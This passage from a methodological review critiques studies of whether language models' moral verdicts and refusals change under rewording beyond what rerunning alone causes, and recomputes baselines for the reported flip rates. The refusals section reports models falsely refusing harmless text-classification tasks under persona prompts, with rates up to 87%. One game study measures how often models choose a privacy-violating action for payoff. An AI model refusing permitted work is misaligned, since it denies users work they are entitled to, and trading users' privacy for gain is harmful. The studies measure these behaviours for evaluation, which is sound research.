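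The proprietary models, such as GPT-4o, ran at default temperatures. If each prompt got only one answer, the spread across prompts already includes sampling noise, and adding $\sigma_{seed}$ counts that noise twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the opposite problem because its $\sigma_{seed}$ is zero on every question. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the zeros to the lack of a seed setting in Anthropic's service. Without that setting, a researcher cannot repeat a particular random draw but can still rerun a prompt, and the answers can still differ. Nguyen and Ahmad call Claude's ratios lower bounds.

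The thirty prompts were not strict paraphrases either. Each combined one of three tones (neutral, friendly or combative) with one of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average human being, a typical person or a world citizen. A world citizen might reasonably report less national pride than an average person. The effect of tone is useful to know, but it is separate from whether the model gives the same answer to the same request.

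Adding standard deviations also overstates the noise, because for independent sources the variances add. If $\sigma_{seed}$ and $\sigma_{prompt}$ are each 0.6 times $\sigma_{culture}$, adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, while combining their variances gives 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a cautious upper bound on the noise. This is cautious when concluding that a model is reliable, but it makes a finding of unreliability easier to reach. Combining the variances can lower a ratio by at most a factor of 1.41. The 14 cases with ratios above 2 would therefore stay above 1, and the total number of cases above 1 would be between 14 and 49.

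The threshold also applies to a single answer. An average over many prompts is more precise, so a model's average position may still be measurable when the ratio is above 1.

The study accidentally showed how much a small rewording can matter. An early version used the phrase "the role of God" because one model, AceGPT, had refused the survey's original question, "How important is God". The reworded question had the highest median ratio of the ten, at 1.45. When Nguyen and Ahmad restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95. They explain that the rewording had hidden AceGPT's inconsistent refusals.

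Nguyen and Ahmad collected forty answers for each model and question, thirty across prompts and ten from rerunning one prompt. They could have separated wording from sampling more cleanly with the same number of answers by running twenty prompts twice each, all at the same temperature. They could then have subtracted the sampling noise from the differences between prompts.

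## How much inconsistency remains after allowing for resampling

Two studies of moral judgment report how often a model's judgment flips when the prompt is reworded, alongside a baseline from rerunning the original wording. One baseline is too high for a fair comparison and the other is too low.

### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, run at temperature 0.4, chose one of five verdicts for each post: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. Each model judged each original post three times, and its most common verdict became its reference. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then edited every post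 in eleven ways. Each of the four models judged each edited post once, and a verdict that differed from its reference counted as a flip.

Three of the edits should not matter: removing a minor sentence, changing a detail such as the weather, and adding a sentence of trivia. These surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Two edits that van Nuenen and Sachdeva call point-of-view shifts flipped 24.3%. The other six added a persuasive line, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", and flipped 10.8%.

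A persuasive line can be real evidence, so the flips it causes don't measure sensitivity to rewording alone. One narrator asked whether it was wrong to question a girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, given her anxiety, and three of the four models blamed no one. When the edit replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming the narrator. A human reader might also judge the narrator more harshly for showing no doubt.

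Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface flips fall within the models' "noise floor", which they put at 4% to 13%. Each model's floor is the share of posts on which its three runs did not all agree. GPT-4.1 gave three identical verdicts on 96.1% of posts, so its floor is 3.9%. But a surface flip is a difference between one new answer and the majority of three, which is less likely to occur by chance than a disagreement among three answers.

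Suppose only two verdicts are possible and the model gives one of them with probability $p$. The chance that three runs do not all agree is

$$3p(1-p)$$

The chance that a fourth run of the same post differs from the majority of the other three is

$$p(1-p)\,[1 + 4p(1-p)]$$

The ratio of the fourth-run figure to the stated floor is $[1+4p(1-p)]/3$. It is close to one third if the model nearly always gives the same verdict and rises to two thirds at $p = 0.5$. A matching floor is therefore between one third and two thirds of the stated one. Having five possible verdicts could raise the ratio a little, but three runs gave three different verdicts on only 40 posts.

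| Model | Point-of-view flips | Surface flips | Stated floor | Matching floor | Surface flips above matching floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 4.7 to 6.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.8% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 3.0 to 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.0% | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | −0.7 to 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30.2% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 1.1 to 4.3 |
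| All four | 24.3% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 2.0 to 4.7 |

On average, surface edits flip verdicts 2 to 5 percentage points more often than a rerun would. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the flip rate from surface edits exceeds even the stated floor. DeepSeek is the only model whose surface flips could all be due to sampling randomness. The published conclusion compares an average over four models with a range whose upper end comes from DeepSeek alone.

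Sampling randomness alone also doesn't seem to explain the surface flip rates. DeepSeek's verdicts vary between reruns more than three times as often as GPT-4.1's, so if randomness caused all the surface flips, DeepSeek should have roughly three times as many. The actual rates are close, at 8.2% and 7.3%.

Some of the surplus may come from edits that changed more than they should have. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. One surface edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the models changed their verdict. Edits like this could account for a good part of a surplus of a few points.

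Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that posts whose verdicts vary between reruns flip more often after an edit. The correlation is 0.37 to 0.71 in their abstract, depending on the model, but 0.23 to 0.49 in the results section. The lower figures come from measuring variation on fourteen runs and flips against a fifteenth. The higher ones may come from a calculation without this separation, but the paper does not explain the difference.

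Neither set of figures is much evidence about the effect of wording. A post that gets different verdicts on different runs will also get different verdicts after an edit that has no effect, so sampling randomness alone would produce a correlation between the two. Flips are more informative on posts whose verdicts hardly varied between reruns. The fitted flip rate for those posts was still 15% to 25%, although this estimate pools all eleven edits, including the persuasive ones.

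### What changed along with the narrator

The point-of-view flips are far above any version of the floor, exceeding the matching floor by 19 to 22 points on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally relevant, but their two edits suggest another explanation.

One edit, which retells the post in the third person and calls the poster "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other flipped 21.3%. It keeps the first person but removes the references to Reddit, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" becomes "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Most of the effect therefore appears without a change of narrator, and the third person adds only about 6 percentage points.

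The instructions probably changed as well. One passage of the paper describes them as identical for all edits, but another describes them as tailored to each form of the story, and the templates in the appendix differ. The prompt for an original post identifies it as a post from the forum and requires an answer in the forum's acronyms, such as "NTA" for "Not the Asshole". The prompt for a retold version calls it an "ethical dilemma" and requires labels such as "Main_At_Fault". Forum members mostly side with the poster, and the acronyms may lead the model to do the same.

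Resampling can't explain the effect, but the effect comes from the retelling, the labels and the mention of the forum combined. Running the original posts with the new labels would show how much the labels contribute.

### The answering format

Changing the answering instructions also flipped many verdicts. Requiring the models to explain before giving a verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message flipped 22.5%. Both rates are slightly below the 24.3% for the point-of-view shifts. Removing the instructions flipped 55.0%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the task matters more than anything else they varied.

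However, these rates come from only 100 unedited posts, chosen so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were spread equally over four categories. In the full collection, more than half of all verdicts blame the other party, and these are by far the most stable, with only 8.9% flipping after an edit. For verdicts that blame no one, the paper gives both 30.2% and 54.0%, either of which is much higher. The balanced sample has a much larger share of posts whose verdicts flip easily, so any change, or even a simple rerun, would flip more verdicts in it. The floor for the full collection is therefore too low for this comparison. The three original runs of these 100 posts would provide a better one, but the paper does not report it.

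Some effects are too large for sampling randomness to explain, even under a higher estimate of that randomness. Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, and of the four models, GPT-4.1 is the most consistent on reruns. The same move flipped 11% of Claude's verdicts, and sampling randomness could account for much of that change. The system-message version also has shorter definitions of the verdicts, so position was not the only difference.

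The labels behind the 55% figure are also unreliable. Without instructions, the models wrote ordinary advice, which another model sorted into the five verdicts. On 59 test answers, its labels matched those of two human raters 47.5% and 55.9% of the time, while the raters matched each other 67.8% of the time. With agreement this low, the labelling model will often give different verdicts to two answers that mean the same thing.

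Overall shares are better evidence here than flips, because rerunning at the same settings doesn't change the expected shares. The share of verdicts that put the fault on the narrator alone fell from 38.2% with the standard instructions to 9.2% without instructions. Part of this fall is probably due to the labeller, which found no verdict in 40% of the test answers, compared with 15% to 19% for the human raters. The rest is consistent with what the models wrote, which was mostly sympathy and practical advice.

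Reasoning before answering made little difference to consistency across formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats for 69.2% of texts with its reasoning mode on and 67.8% with it off. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so for 61.3% of texts, and V3 for 58.6%. A model whose verdicts vary between reruns can't agree perfectly across formats, so these figures also combine sampling randomness with sensitivity to format.

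### Fifty clinical dilemmas

Chandak and colleagues ran each wording ten times, which gives a much better picture of how the model's answers to it vary. Their test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 clinical cases in which each of two recommendations serves some medical values at the expense of others. The values are respect for the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, and fairness. Two physicians approved every case. In one case, a very premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain is on a ventilator. The parents want doctors to continue all treatment, and the model must recommend either intensive care or comfort care.

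Twelve models answered each case ten times at temperature 1. For eleven of them the median entropy was zero, so each made the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the cases.

To find out whether this steadiness depended on the phrasing, Chandak and colleagues tested three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on reworded cases. For each value in a case, GPT-5.2 identified the phrase that expressed it and wrote ten paraphrases, at five strengths meant to change between 20% and 100% of the words. The rest of the case stayed the same. The models answered every version ten times at temperature 1, and the original ten times as a retest. The flip rate of a version is the share of its ten answers that differ from the model's majority choice in the retest.

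The average flip rate stayed below 9% at every paraphrase strength, compared with 3% for the retest. Reversing the phrase, so that a patient who had wanted one treatment now wanted the other, raised the rate to 23%. Chandak and colleagues call the paraphrase rates statistically indistinguishable from the retest rate and conclude that the models respond to the values in a case rather than its wording.

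That last claim rests on a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the flip rates and checks whether those from one group tend to rank higher. The p-value of 0.58 does not show that the rates are equal. The test is also poorly suited to the question because it can miss rare but complete reversals, which a study of paraphrase sensitivity should detect. Suppose that most flip rates are zero with or without a paraphrase, but one paraphrase in twenty completely reverses the model's decision. The average flip rate rises by 5 percentage points, but 95% of the values stay the same, so the ranks barely change.

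Another of their tests did find that flip rates rose slightly with the strength of the paraphrase (correlation 0.046, p = 0.002). Chandak and colleagues call the trend negligible because it explains less than 0.3% of the variance, but a small share of variance can still include some large effects. But the p-value is probably too low. A correlation this weak reaches 0.002 only with about 4,500 observations, so the test apparently treated every paraphrase of the 50 cases as independent. Stronger paraphrases are also more likely to change the meaning, and Chandak and colleagues describe no human check of the paraphrases.

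The retest baseline is too low because the ten retest answers also determine the majority they are scored against. If a model chooses at random, about 34% of its retest answers will differ from their majority, excluding ties. Ten new answers to the same wording would differ from that majority 50% of the time. For a model that makes the same choice nine times in ten, the two figures are almost equal.

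This bias can't explain the whole gap. It is largest for cases where the model is equally likely to give either answer, and even if all the retest flips came from such cases, the matching baseline would be about 4.5% instead of 3%. Paraphrasing therefore adds at most about 6 points, and between 4.5 and 6 if the highest average was close to 9%. Reversing the phrase adds about 20 points over the retest, so the effect of paraphrasing could be almost a third as large as the effect of reversing the ethical content. Flip rates for each case would show whether the paraphrasing effect comes from a few complete reversals or many slight shifts.

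In July 2026 Chandak and colleagues gave the original cases to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same prompt and ten runs per case. It made the same recommendation in at least nine of the ten runs on 46 of the 50 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. Its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on six cases. Some of these may have been close calls, since GPT-5.2 fell short of nine matching runs on ten cases. The rerun used no paraphrases, but it shows that both the baseline and the verdicts can change between model versions. A researcher who measures the baseline on one version and counts flips under paraphrase on the next could easily mistake the effect of the update for an effect of wording.

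### Smaller tests of moral choices

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 short scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. Twenty of the scenarios formed ten paraphrase pairs, and each model answered every wording three times. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs. Madur therefore rejects the hypothesis that surface changes cause more than trivial flips in verdict.

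Ten pairs are too few to show that a model rarely flips. A model that flips on 20% of all such pairs would still be consistent on 9 or 10 of the ten about 38% of the time. Pooling the five models helps little because they all saw the same pairs, which Madur wrote without an outside check.

Madur reports that verdicts varied across three runs of the same wording on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. This is only a rough baseline for the paraphrase test. It counts any disagreement among three answers, while the paraphrase test appears to compare the majority verdict for one wording with the majority verdict for another, and majorities of three differ less often by chance.

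Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested how models act in games rather than how they judge stories. In one game, the model runs an AI company and decides each month whether to train its product on data that violates users' privacy, which wins customers from a rival. For two versions of the games, the researchers wrote three paraphrases of the prompt, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 played each one with five random seeds. The share of moral choices differed from the share under the original prompt by 1.8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

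Backmann and colleagues do not compare this with the variation between seeds under one wording, but the missing baseline matters less here. The two figures imply a typical difference of about 3 points, whether or not increases and decreases cancelled out in the average. Sampling randomness tends to make such differences larger, so the effect of wording alone is probably smaller. But the result covers only twelve comparisons, and a paraphrase has little room to change the result when a model nearly always makes the same choice. DeepSeek-R1, for example, made the moral choice only 15% of the time across all the games with a moral story.

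*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) takes the opposite approach, using many questions and no sampling. Alhetelah and Ahmad wrote 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases that people checked. Five models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" under deterministic settings. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to phrasing.

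This set of paraphrases is much larger and better checked than Madur's, but the abstract mentions no reruns. Deterministic settings do not always give repeatable answers, especially from a model that reasons at length. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate small shifts on evenly balanced questions. Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute the differences mainly to alignment strategy and reasoning design, not model size. But the five models differ in all of these respects, and in how often they are undecided, so comparing them can't really show which factor is responsible.

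A lower flip rate is not always an improvement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model to argue well about moral dilemmas. On Scherrer and colleagues' hard scenarios, the share of verdicts that flipped when the two options changed places fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model became slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often. Its answers were sampled at temperature 0.7, so part of the fall in flips may reflect less randomness in a model that had learned to sound decisive.

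### Refusals

The evidence on refusals is thinner. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied false refusals when a prompt asks a model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, while classifying text. The study covered 16 open models, 15 such personas and three tasks: rating a text's offensiveness, rating its politeness, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

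The prompt came in nine versions, combining three phrasings with three answer formats. One format asked an open question, another added "Only answer with the label", and the strictest also told the model that it had to pick an option. Testing every combination of persona and prompt on every text would have cost too much, so Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues drew ten at random for each text. They ran each once at temperature zero and identified refusals using a list of opening phrases such as "I'm sorry".

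The choice of model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the prompt. On the offensiveness task, refusal rates ranged from 0% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 87% for Llama 2 13B.

The prompt ranks low overall, but it has a very large effect on some models. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 17.3% of the offensiveness prompts overall but 52.0% of those with an open question. Open questions made up about a third of the prompts, so they account for practically all of its refusals, and its refusal rate under the two stricter formats must have been close to zero. The same is true of Gemma 2 9B, which refused 13.2% overall and 39.7% of the open questions. Ten of the 16 models hardly refused anything in any format, and the two Llama 2 models refused open questions less often than their own average. An overall ranking averages these patterns together. The study's regression has terms for the model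 and the prompt but not for their interaction, so it can't capture how the prompt's effect differs between models.

Resampling can't explain such a gap, because each format covered more than 15,000 offensiveness prompts per model and chance flips would largely cancel out in the average. But the gap is an effect of the answering instructions, not of paraphrase, since the model can explain its answer to an open question but not when told "Only answer with the label". The study also can't show how much more often the answer for a particular text would flip after rewording than after a rerun.

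Measuring the inconsistency that remains after allowing for resampling requires several strict paraphrases of each request and several runs of each paraphrase. Crossed tests of this kind appear to be rare for refusals. Larsen only reran requests, Anonto and colleagues only reworded them, and Ibrahim and Zaki did both but did not use strict paraphrases. *Which Words a Model Fears* is perhaps the closest substitute. It compares alarming words with inert ones and reports an effect above a baseline, but only for words chosen because they sound dangerous.

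### People as a yardstick

None of these studies measured how often people change a moral verdict when they see the same dilemma again, though that would be useful to know. The nearest data come from the 25 physicians who answered the VALUEPRISM cases for Chandak and colleagues. The physicians split about 72 to 28 on a typical case, while only 3% of the models' retest answers differed from the same model's majority answer.

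Each physician saw each case only once, however, so the split shows disagreement between physicians. It doesn't show whether an individual physician would be as consistent as a model or much less so. The models were also no more likely to vary on the cases that divided the panel than on the others.

A proper comparison would ask the same physicians about the same cases twice, some weeks apart, repeating the original wording for half of the cases and paraphrasing the other half. The physicians' paraphrase sensitivity would be how much more often their answers changed on the paraphrased cases than on the repeated ones. Even then, people may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, while each run of a model starts afresh, so retesting would tend to make people look steadier than they would be without the memory.

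### The studies side by side

The table uses the matching baselines calculated above where the published figures allow it. It also includes two studies from earlier sections for comparison. "Unknown" means the published figures do not allow a subtraction, not that the effect is small.

| Study | Kind of rewording | Runs per wording | Baseline | Effect above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Surface edits to Reddit posts | 3 for the original, 1 for each edit | 2.8–5.5% (stated as 8.3%) | 2 to 5 points |
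| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Retelling, with new answer labels | 3 for the original, 1 for each edit | 2.8–5.5% (stated as 8.3%) | 19 to 22 points |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Answering format | 1 for each new format | None for the same posts | Unknown; 22.5–55.0% flipped in total |
| Chandak and colleagues | Paraphrases of value-laden phrases | 10 | 3–4.5% (stated as 3%) | At most about 6 points |
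| Madur | Ten paraphrase pairs | 3 | Rough guide only | Unknown; 0 or 1 pair in ten flipped |
| Backmann and colleagues | Paraphrased game prompts | 5 | None reported | Unknown; 1.8 points in total |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad | Five paraphrases of each opinion question | Deterministic settings | None mentioned | Unknown |
| Li and colleagues | Neutral rewriting of a practical choice | 4 | Four answers to the original | Average choice moved by −5.6 to +2.1 points, none significant |
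| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Phrasing and answer format (refusals) | 1, at temperature zero | None | Unknown for single texts; about 50 points between formats for one model |
| Anonto and colleagues | Five rewordings of harmless prompts (refusals) | 1, at temperature zero | None | Unknown |
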